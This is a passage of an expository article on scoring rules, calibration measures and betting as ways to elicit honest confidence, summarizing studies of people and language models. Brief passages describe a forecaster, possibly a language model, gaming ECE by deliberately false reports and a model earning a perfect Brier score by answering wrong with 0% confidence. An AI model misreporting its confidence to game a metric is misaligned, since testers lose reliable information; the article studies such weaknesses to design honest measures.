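Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 is greater than p, which means p is above 2/3, or about 67%. Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 is greater than 4p − 2, which means p is above 4/5, or 80%. Treating each step up as a bet gives the same thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 more mark for a right answer and loses 2 more for a wrong one, which sets a threshold of 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 more and loses 4 more, which sets a threshold of 4/5.

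Level 1 carries no risk, so a student never has a reason to leave a question blank. Level 2 is best for any confidence between 67% and 80%, so students also have no reason to distinguish between confidence levels in that range.

*Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for the teaching platform Moodle, tells students that misrepresenting their certainty can't raise their expected mark. The scheme uses numbered levels because people disagree about what words like "sure" mean. In one example, a student gets 80% of the answers right and averages 1.5 marks. With the same accuracy, the student would have averaged 1.2 by choosing level 2 or level 3 for every answer, so knowing which answers were reliable added 0.3.

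UCL used the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) split each exam into odd and even questions and compared how well certainty-based marks and a simple count of right answers on one half predicted the same measure on the other. The correlation was 0.859 for certainty-based marks and 0.814 for the simple count. Certainty-based marks on one half also predicted the simple count on the other half slightly better than the simple count did.

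This shows that the students' certainty levels contained information about what they knew. It doesn't show that having marks at stake made the levels more honest, because no group of students stated their certainty without marks at stake. Gardner-Medwin also raised the scores of students who had used a level badly, by reassigning those answers to the level that fitted their accuracy. His figures therefore mostly reflect how well students separated their more reliable answers from their less reliable ones, not how well they matched the thresholds. The students had practised with the scheme beforehand, and their remaining errors were mostly from underconfidence. The adjustment exceeded 2% because of underconfidence on 18% of papers and because of overconfidence on 3.1%.

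### What a small exaggeration costs

The proofs show that an honest report earns the most, but not how much more it earns. The table gives the average loss from various reports when the true probability is 70%.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
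| 100% | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

The columns use different scales, and multiplying a proper rule by ten leaves it proper, so only the pattern within each column matters. Reporting 99% instead of 80% makes the loss from misreporting about 8 times as large under the Brier score, 28 times under the log score and 6 times under the spherical score.

The incentive to report honestly is very weak when a report is already close to the true probability. Under the Brier score, reporting 80% when the true probability is 70% lowers the score by an average of 0.01 points, while the difference between being right and wrong at 80% is 0.60 points. The exaggerated report scores better than the honest one on the 70% of questions answered correctly, and does worse on average only because it loses more on the other 30%. Over 100 questions, a model that reports 80% each time still has about an 11% chance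 of beating one that reports 70%. It takes about 340 questions for the average loss from exaggerating to reach twice its standard error.

Every smooth proper scoring rule penalizes small misreports only slightly. The expected score is highest at the honest report, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak, so halving a small misreport cuts the expected loss to about a quarter. Under the Brier score, reporting 75% when the true probability is 70% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025. Multiplying all the points by ten would increase the average loss, but it would increase the effect of luck by the same factor. A tester who cares about one particular threshold can give it extra weight, but this weakens the incentive at other thresholds.

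The log score is much harsher at the extremes. A wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99% confidence, −6.9 at 99.9% and minus infinity at 100%, so a single error made with complete certainty outweighs any number of good reports. Many models would quickly receive a score of minus infinity, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was often wrong at 100% confidence in Dai and Wang's tests. Researchers who train models on log scores therefore usually limit the scores. Wu and colleagues treat any confidence above a chosen maximum as equal to that maximum, and any confidence below a chosen minimum as equal to that minimum. The rule remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because with a maximum of 99%, a model that is 99.9% sure earns the same whether it reports 99% or 100%.

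### Why ECE and AUROC do not reward honesty

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor basis for a wager. As in the first section's example, a model can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which hides any information it has about which answers are reliable.

An honest model can have a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than one that always says 50%, even when its probabilities are perfect. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster gives a different number for each event, so every group of equal reports contains a single event. If the forecaster says 0.58 and the event happens, the gap is 0.42. Every gap is at least one third, so the ECE is too. A forecaster who says 50% every time has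 only one group, and the ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows.

Sorting reports into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 100 events and ten equally full bins, luck alone gives the honest forecaster an average ECE of about 0.12, compared with about 0.04 for the one who always says 50%. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that, in general, the error from luck grows with the square root of the number of bins.

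A forecaster who sees results along the way can cheat more precisely. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes one who first reports 50% for each of a series of coin flips. If more than half come up heads, the forecaster later reports 50% for some events that certainly won't happen, until exactly half of the "50%" events have occurred. These deliberate false reports bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero. A language model that could see its running record in a conversation could do the same.

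Hartline and colleagues proved that all calibration measures known at the time shared this weakness. Under each of them, replacing a set of reports with their average never increased the measured error, whatever the outcomes. They then constructed a measure without this weakness. It splits the reports at a randomly chosen boundary, adds up the differences between reports and outcomes on each side, squares the two totals, and divides the sum of the squares by the square of the number of reports. The final figure is the average of this result over all possible boundaries. Its expected value is the forecaster's error against the true probabilities plus a term for luck that the reports can't affect. Honest reports therefore give the lowest expected value, for the same reason as in the proof for the Brier score.

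The new measure no longer rewards a forecaster for hiding information, but it gives little reward for revealing it. On a long test, every calibrated forecaster scores close to zero, including one who always reports the average. The measure may also fail when the forecaster, like a language model, picks one of several answers and reports its confidence in that answer. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* shows that applying a truthful yes-or-no measure directly to that confidence doesn't preserve truthfulness.

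AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it depends only on the order of the reports. A model that is 40% sure of one answer and 70% sure of another can report 98% and 99% without lowering its score. Honest reports put the answers in the best order, but any dishonest reports that keep this order score equally well.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Take a group of answers with the same stated confidence c, and let a be the share that were right. The average squared error in the group is

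a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

This is the equation from the proof of properness, with the observed share in place of the model's probability. Averaged over all groups, the first term measures miscalibration. The second term can be split again with a standard result about variances, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) explains. If A is the overall accuracy, the average of a(1 − a) equals A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)². The result is

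Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty.

Resolution, the average of (a − A)², is large when the groups differ in accuracy, which means the reports separate good answers from bad ones. Base uncertainty, A(1 − A), is the score a model would get by always reporting its overall accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as a benchmark. By that benchmark, reports are useful only if their resolution is greater than their miscalibration.

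In the first section, four of the five answers with 90% confidence were right, as were two of the five with 60% confidence. Six of the ten answers were therefore right, so base uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three sets of reports below.

| Reports for the two groups | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.225 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
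| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

ECE ranks the overconfident model last, but the Brier score ranks it above the model that always says 60%, because the overconfident model's numbers still carry information about which answers to trust. Correcting those numbers to 80% and 40% removes the miscalibration and keeps the resolution.

Damani and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. Their model answered 63% of a set of multi-step factual questions correctly, and they compared several ways of estimating its confidence in those answers. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE and Brier score were both 0.36. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations had a much better ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.24, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Always reporting 63% would have given a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. So despite its good calibration,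 the classifier was no more useful than this constant report. The token probabilities were unusable as stated, but they contained more information, which a correction could bring out.

An earlier study had recommended a method for correcting the confidence of image classifiers because it gave the lowest calibration error. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, used the Brier score to test this method on seven classifiers. On images from ten categories, it cut average miscalibration from 0.00063 to 0.00009 but made the classifiers much worse at telling categories apart. The Brier score more than doubled, and the share of misclassified images rose from 4.9% to 11%. Another method, which smoothed the adjusted probabilities instead of putting them into bins, reduced miscalibration without this loss.

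Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score, not only squared error, can be split into terms that include calibration and resolution. A tester can therefore choose a rule for its incentives and still tell which part of the score has changed.

Base uncertainty is the same for all weather forecasters in a city because they face the same rain, but for a language model it depends on the model's accuracy, because the outcome is whether its own answer is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer scores 0.0475, far better than the corrected model above, although its reports don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing models' Brier scores therefore reveals little about their honesty unless their answers are the same. A model can even get a perfect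 Brier score by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence in them.

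## Reading a probability from the size of a bet

A tester can give a model some points, let it stake as many as it likes on its answer, and infer its confidence from the size of the stake instead of asking for a probability. But the best stake depends on the model's attitude to risk as well as on the probability of winning, so a tester who misjudges that attitude will also misread the probability.

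### Why maximizing points leads to all-or-nothing bets

Suppose a model has 100 points and can stake any share f of them on its answer at even odds, so it gains the amount staked if it is right and loses that amount if it is wrong. If its answer has probability p of being right, its average balance after the bet is

100 × (1 + f(2p − 1)).

When p is above 50%, the model's average points rise with f, so a model that maximizes them should stake everything. When p is below 50%, it should stake nothing. The size of the bet therefore shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below 50%, which an error penalty of 1 point would also show.

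Betting everything is also a poor plan for a series of bets. A model that is right 60% of the time and stakes its whole balance ten times in a row ends with 619 points on average. But it has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and finishing with 102,400 points, and a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing.

### The Kelly bet

The size of a stake becomes informative if the bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its balance instead of the balance itself. With logarithmic utility, doubling a balance is worth the same whether it starts at 10 points or 10,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad. At even odds, the expected change in the logarithm is

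p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and its slope as f changes is

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f).

The slope is zero when f = 2p − 1. This share is called the Kelly bet, after John Larry Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who described it in 1956. A bettor who is 60% sure should stake 20% of the balance, and one who is 90% sure should stake 80%. An observer can reverse the formula to get p = (1 + f)/2, so a stake of 50% implies a confidence of 75%.

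At even odds, a model that can bet only on its own answer should stake nothing if its confidence is below 50%. A tester can measure lower confidence by offering better odds. If the model stakes q points on each contract that returns a total of 1 point for a right answer, the Kelly bet is (p − q)/(1 − q) of its balance, where p is its confidence. When q is 0.10, a model that is 40% sure should stake a third of its points.

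Kelly betting is closely related to the log score. A model that makes the Kelly bet for a confidence of c at even odds multiplies its balance by 2c if it is right and by 2(1 − c) if it is wrong. The logarithm of its balance therefore changes by ln 2 + ln c or by ln 2 + ln(1 − c), which is the log score plus a constant. Over a series of bets these factors multiply, so the log scores add up. At a contract price of q, the change equals the model's log score minus the log score of a forecaster who reports q. The balance grows in the long run only if the model's forecasts have a better average log score than the prices.

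Overconfidence lowers a model's score under this arrangement. If a model starts with 100 points, wins 60 out of 100 bets and stakes 20% of its current points each time, it ends with about 750. If it stakes 40% each time, which would be the right stake if it were 70% sure of winning, it ends with 78.

### A cautious bettor looks unsure

Reading a confidence from a bet in this way works only if the bettor has logarithmic utility. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. It is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious bettors. At even odds, the best stake satisfies

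(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ).

Suppose a bettor with a γ of 2 is 90% sure. The odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the square root of 9 is 3, so the best stake is 50%. An observer who assumes a Kelly bet will infer a confidence of 75%.

The table gives the best stake for three bettors, followed by the confidence that an observer who assumes a Kelly bet would infer.

| True confidence | Bold bettor (γ = 0.5) | Kelly bettor (γ = 1) | Cautious bettor (γ = 2) |
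|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | stakes 38%, looks 69% sure | stakes 20%, looks 60% sure | stakes 10%, looks 55% sure |
| 75% | stakes 80%, looks 90% sure | stakes 50%, looks 75% sure | stakes 27%, looks 63% sure |
| 90% | stakes 98%, looks 99% sure | stakes 80%, looks 90% sure | stakes 50%, looks 75% sure |

A single stake can't determine both a bettor's confidence and their attitude to risk (γ). A stake of 50% fits a bettor who is 75% sure with a γ of 1, 90% sure with a γ of 2, or 96% sure with a γ of 3.

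If γ stays the same from question to question, this distortion is fairly harmless. Larger stakes still mean higher confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change, and a tester with enough graded answers can correct for it. But if the bettor becomes more cautious as the balance grows or after a loss, a smaller stake may no longer mean lower confidence.

Proper scoring rules have the same weakness when each extra unit of the reward is not worth the same to the forecaster. The proofs for the Brier score assume a forecaster who maximizes expected points. Suppose instead that a report of c pays 1 − (1 − c)² dollars if the answer is right and 1 − c² dollars if it is wrong, and that the forecaster has logarithmic utility for the payment. A forecaster who is 80% sure then does best by reporting about 70%, which pays slightly less than a report of 80% if the answer is right but more if it is wrong.

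### Paying in chances to win a prize

Economists have found ways to make honesty the best policy whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. One is to pay with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of amounts of money. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a general version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). For a yes-or-no question with an $8 prize, it works like this:

1. The forecaster reports a probability.
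2. The experimenter learns the outcome and calculates the squared error, as in the Brier score.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The forecaster wins $8 if the squared error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise wins nothing.

A forecaster who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning $8 if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. The only other outcome is winning nothing, so forecasters should want the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. That chance is 1 minus the expected squared error, so an honest report maximizes it for the same reason that it gives the best expected Brier score.

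The other method compares the forecaster's belief with a lottery of known odds. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the original procedure in 1964 to measure how much people value something, and Edi Karni described a version for probabilities in 2009. The forecaster reports a probability c, and a computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is higher than c, the forecaster gets a lottery ticket that wins a prize with probability r. Otherwise, the forecaster wins the same prize if the answer is right.

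Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure but reports 90%. If the draw is 80%, the forecaster is stuck with a 70% chance of winning and misses a lottery with an 80% chance. If the same forecaster reports 50% and the draw is 60%, the procedure swaps a 70% chance for a 60% one. An honest report avoids both mistakes. The overall chance of winning is

cp + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (c − p)²/2,

which is highest when c = p. A misreport costs half as much as it does under the binarized rule. Reporting 80% instead of 70% lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

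### Wagers as a test of awareness

Psychologists have used bets to find out whether people are aware of what they know. In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed post-decision wagering, in which a person makes a decision and then bets a small or large amount that it was correct. One of their subjects, GY, had blindsight, a condition in which people can respond correctly to things they report not seeing. According to the encyclopedia article *Post-decision wagering*, GY could bet 1 or 2, and he did not consistently choose the larger bet after correct judgements in his blind field. Persaud and colleagues took winnings missed in this way as evidence that people were unaware that their decisions were correct.

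Proponents of wagering thought it would work better than asking people how confident they are. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024), a review of such measures, lists their reasons. They expected the desire for money to discourage people from withholding knowledge they were unsure of, and they thought people found betting more natural than rating their own confidence. Testers have much the same hopes for wagers with AI systems.

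A small bet need not mean a lack of confidence. At even odds, anyone who is more than 50% sure earns more on average from the larger bet, but Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, point out that people don't bet this way. In an earlier experiment with bets of one, two or three tokens, people were more accurate after medium bets than after small ones, so they must often have had some knowledge when they bet less than the maximum.

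Dienes and Seth then directly compared wagers with stated confidence. They had 70 students memorize strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The students then saw 60 new strings, half of which followed the same rules, and judged whether each one did. After each judgement, 40 students bet one or two sweets on being right, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree.

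| | Wagers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 65% | 67% |
| Low bets, or "guessing" | 63% | 46% |
| Gap in accuracy between high and low confidence | 10.5 points | 15.2 points |

Wagers separated right answers from wrong ones no better than words did. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but the data ruled out an advantage for wagers of more than about 2 percentage points. The students also seemed less willing to show confidence when they had to bet on it.

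For the last 50 students, the researchers also measured risk aversion by asking how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. Among the 30 who bet, the more risk-averse students appeared to be less aware of what they knew (a correlation of 0.52). Among the 20 who used words, there was no significant correlation. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the theory predicts its direction. The stakes were also mild, since students who ended up in debt didn't have to pay.

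Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested the effect of the stakes more directly. Thirteen people saw letter strings for a fraction of a second, decided whether each was a word, and bet on their decision. The small bet was always 50p, and the large one was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the large bet grew, people chose it less often after correct decisions, although they were just as good at recognizing words. Someone looking only at the bets would have concluded that the participants had become less aware of what they saw.

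Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, explained this pattern well. In Fleming and Dolan's fitted model, losses counted on average 2.74 times as much as gains. If we ignore the curvature of the model's utility function, someone with this average weighting should take an even-odds bet only when more than 73% sure, the same threshold that a stated penalty of 2.74 points would set. For the hardest strings, larger bets also made people worse at betting high on the right decisions. Their sensitivity to their own correctness fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets, and correcting the bets afterwards could not recover the lost information.

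Recent wins and losses can also affect bets. *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* reports experiments in which people bet more after a losing streak, but their stated confidence didn't rise and was generally higher after wins. Reading their bets as confidence would have misled an observer, and a fixed correction for risk aversion couldn't have removed the error.

Dienes and Seth's remedy was "no-loss gambling", in which a person bets either on their own decision or on a random process and can't lose either way. This removed the effect of risk aversion. The matching procedure is a finer version of the same idea. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (2014) used a perceptual task to compare matching with direct ratings on a numerical scale and bets scored with a quadratic rule. Matching gave the reports that best fitted the predictions of signal detection theory.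 The researchers suggest that bets did worse partly because people had to translate a probability into a stake.

### When people saw how the payments worked

A payment scheme can reward honesty in theory and still make reports worse. In Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, experimenters told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 3 in 10. The students then reported the probability of red, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. The experimenters paid them using the binarized rule with an $8 prize, and told everyone that the most accurate report would give the best chance of winning. Beyond that, groups of about 60 students received different information.

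| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 22% | 20% |
| Also a verbal description of the procedure | 25% | 28% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 42% | 53% |
| Also a calculator that worked out the overall chance | 33% | 40% |

People who saw the exact chances of winning gave about twice as many false reports as those who had only the general assurance, and their errors tended towards 50%. Moving towards 50% may have looked attractive because of how it changes the chances. If a person knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70%, the chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. One participant kept reporting 50% because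 that gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

Measured risk aversion didn't predict who gave false reports. The binarized rule had removed the effect of risk aversion, as intended, but people still hedged between the two outcomes or failed to combine the chances correctly. The calculator helped people combine the chances and eliminated the pull towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

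The same thing happened in another experiment, where students added numbers in a four-person tournament and estimated their chance of having come first. When the students weren't shown the exact payoffs, men rated their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were shown the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, so displaying them hid a difference in confidence that the experimenters wanted to measure.

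*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards 50%, but it reanalysed the original data, so it isn't independent evidence. The original experiment doesn't show that people report more honestly when they have nothing to gain, because every group could win the prize. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, found that complex payment schemes don't always improve on simply asking.

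Danz and colleagues suggest asking a coarser question, such as whether a probability is above 30%, with a stronger incentive. A tester could also copy their design with a language model by asking the same questions twice, once with a full table of payoffs and once with only the assurance that an honest report scores best. If the table moves the reports towards 50%, the model may be responding to the payoffs rather than to its own uncertainty.

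### What carries over to language models

Prompting a model to bet as if it had logarithmic utility doesn't give it that utility, so the model has to recognize the formula, estimate its own probability and apply the formula to that estimate. Some models can apply the formula correctly when they already know the probability. For example, GPT-4o chose exactly the right stake on a fair coin when told which utility to maximize, in a warm-up test in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025).

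Training, by contrast, pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest average reward. If one way of answering earns 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always earns 0.4, training favours the first. This makes training risk-neutral, but only roughly, because developers often rescale or cap rewards. A developer who rewards a model with its balance after each bet will therefore teach it to bet everything or nothing. To teach Kelly betting, the developer has to use the logarithm of the balance as the reward.

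Rewarding a model with chances to win a prize is unnecessary in training. It would replace a Brier-type reward with a prize of 1 or 0 that has the same average, which would leave the best report unchanged and only make the reward noisier. For a model that is 80% sure and reports 80%, the standard deviation of the reward would rise from 0.24 to 0.37.

Being risk-neutral about a training reward doesn't make a model risk-neutral about the dollars or points in a later prompt. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, 2026) tested nine current models' attitudes to risk by having them choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even chances of a low and a high payment. In the test with dollars, the gamble paid either 50% or 150% of its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

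GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. That percentage rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from about 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

We can convert these discounts into values of γ and calculate what an observer would infer from a bet if they assumed the bettor followed the Kelly rule. The table does this for a model that is 90% sure of its answer, assuming it treats a bet on its own answer like the gambles in the study.

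| Model | Apparent confidence when betting around $10 | When betting around $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | over 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 76% |

All four models would look more confident than they are when the stakes are small, because they bet less cautiously than a Kelly bettor. Claude Sonnet 5 would look much less confident if the stakes were very large, even though its true confidence had not changed.

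Some models also valued a gamble differently depending on who would receive the winnings. The researchers estimated the sure amount that each model considered as good as a gamble for 20 tokens or none. A risk-neutral model scores 9.5 on this test. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 when it played for itself and 8.0 when it played for a person, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 9.6 and 7.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 in both cases.

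Newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral. On a similar test, OpenAI's models went from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts at once, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, a newer model that chooses its own bet may bet everything or nothing on its answer, which would make the size of the bet useless as a measure of confidence.

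Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, also found that models often treated lotteries with a $10 prize as maths problems. They most often maximized expected value, and sometimes logarithmic utility. Differences between models became clear only with prizes of $1,000 or more.

Measuring a model's attitude to risk with lotteries may not help a tester correct its bets. Among the 29 models that answered coherently enough to analyse, Fish and colleagues found that choices between lotteries did not predict how risky a model's advice on real dilemmas was, while answers to a personality-style survey did. The correction might still work for bets on answers, which resemble lotteries more than such advice does. But *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models differ both in how cautious they are at a given level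 of perceived risk and in how strongly they react when that level changes, and that their ranking by strength of reaction varied between tasks. A tester would therefore need to fit the correction on graded bets of the same kind and size, and could then use the same graded answers to correct the model's stated confidence.

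## Experiments in which language models bet

If a model's bets reflect its confidence, it should stake more on the answers that turn out to be right, and it should bet on the side that its stated probabilities favour. Researchers have tested both predictions with play money, which in most of the experiments is only a number in a conversation.

### Betting on other models' answers

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking bet on whether six other models would answer questions correctly. The six first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Four of them got between 90% and 97% right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38% and Gemma 2 2B got 22%. The forecasters saw each question and a short description of each of the six, which gave its approximate size but not its name. They made 150 predictions in each of four rounds of 25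 questions, and learned between rounds which answers had been right.

In the control runs, the forecasters only predicted "right" or "wrong". In the betting runs, they started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Their stated goal in the prompt was to finish with as much as possible, and they saw their new balance after each round. Each forecaster completed three runs of each kind, which gave 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without.

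The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs of each kind, a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time if betting made no difference (p = .089). The stakes were also not the only difference between the prompts, since one addressed a "careful forecaster" and the other an "expert gambler and forecaster".

Accuracy improved faster in the betting runs, rising from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, compared with 79.4% to 82.3% in the control runs. The difference in improvement was statistically significant, but nearly half of it came from the betting runs starting four points lower.

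Much of what the forecasters learned was which models to trust. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones, regardless of the question, would have been right 86% of the time, which is better than the forecasters' average with or without bets. With bets, the forecasters came closer to this rule. They predicted success for the two weak models about 31% of the time, compared with 48% without bets. Those models actually succeeded 30% of the time.

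Todasco considers the sizes of the stakes more important than the small gain in accuracy.

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The largest bets were right in 168 of 170 cases, but they made up only 3% of the total. The whole table gives an AUROC of about 0.62 if bets in the same row are treated as ties, so the stakes separated right predictions from wrong ones, but not very well.

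Even this figure may overstate how informative the stakes are, because the forecasters' balances grew along with their accuracy. The average balance was 1.5 million after the first round and 4.3 million after the third. Spread evenly over 150 bets, the average balance at the start of each round allows about 6,700 per bet in the first round and 29,000 in the last. A large stake may partly reflect a late round, when the forecasters already knew which models were weak. The table pools all four rounds, so it can't separate this effect from confidence in a particular prediction.

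The stakes also can't be converted into probabilities. In the first round there were 150 bets to place, and ten maximum stakes would have used up the whole balance. To win the most coins on average, a forecaster should have staked the maximum on roughly the ten predictions it was surest of and one coin on each of the others. It might then have staked the maximum on a prediction it was 97% sure of and one coin on a prediction it was 96% sure of. Under such a budget, stakes show which predictions a forecaster ranks highest but give little information about how likely it thinks they are.

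A small stake can be a misleading sign of confidence. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round, and 70% of those predictions were right. An observer who assumed Kelly bets would have inferred a confidence of barely more than 50%. Qwen may have kept its stakes small only until it had seen some results.

The main weakness of the experiment is that no forecaster gave a numerical confidence. Stakes carried more information than a plain "right" or "wrong", but almost any number would have done so. Asking for a percentage might have worked just as well and would have been easier to answer. Todasco had planned to use Kimi K2 Thinking as a forecaster, but it repeatedly failed to produce valid bets, so Qwen took its place. In three of the nine betting runs, a forecaster staked slightly more than it had.

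The experiment also tested judgements about other models. A forecaster can make those from a description and a record of past results, without access to its own uncertainty, so a model that bets well on Gemma's arithmetic may still judge its own arithmetic poorly.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Pal and colleagues collected probabilities as well as bets, so they could check whether models' bets agreed with their stated beliefs. They tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

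The researchers first used a fair coin to test whether the models could bet sensibly on a known probability. Each model had $100, and the market price for heads implied a probability of 25% or 75%. At 25%, heads is underpriced, so a model should bet on it, staking all its money to maximize average winnings or a third of it to follow the Kelly rule. The researchers tested each model with both goals at both prices. Six of the seven models chose the right side in all four tests, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also got every amount right. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two tests.

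The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first asked each model for its probability without showing it the crowd's forecast. In a separate prompt, they presented the crowd's forecast as a market price and required the model to bet.

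A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it at a price of 45% and against it at a price of 70%. By this standard, no model bet on the side its own belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal called for Kelly bets, most models would have come closer to the best bet for their stated beliefs by betting nothing.

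The models saw the price only when they bet, and it may have changed their estimates, but moving towards the price can't explain why most of them did worse than not betting. Some movement would be sensible, since the price reflects the forecasts of at least a hundred people. If the price is 45% and a model moves from 70% to 55%, it should still bet on the event, only with a smaller stake. That smaller bet is closer than no bet to the best bet for its original belief.

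Seeing the price could still have changed the models' beliefs in some other way. The prompt told the models to form their own estimate and warned that the market might be wrong, which may have led them to look for reasons to disagree with it. Random variation in the bets is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch between bets and stated beliefs, because the sides a model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%. But the models stated their beliefs before seeing the price and placed both sets of bets afterward. A direct test would be to show a model the price, ask it for a probability and then ask it for a bet. Pal and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't establish that the models bet against what they believed when they placed their bets.

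Alternatively, some models may have backed the outcome they thought more likely, regardless of the price. A model that is 60% sure of an event would then bet on it even at a price of 70%. The coin test couldn't have revealed this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

### Searching for answers and standing by them

Pal and colleagues also looked for the same mismatch in settings without money. In one, a model could answer a trivia question itself or call a search tool. The prompt described the tool's answers as reliably correct and instructed the model to search only if it was unsure. The researchers checked whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose, without assuming any particular threshold for "unsure". They used a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and were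 close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

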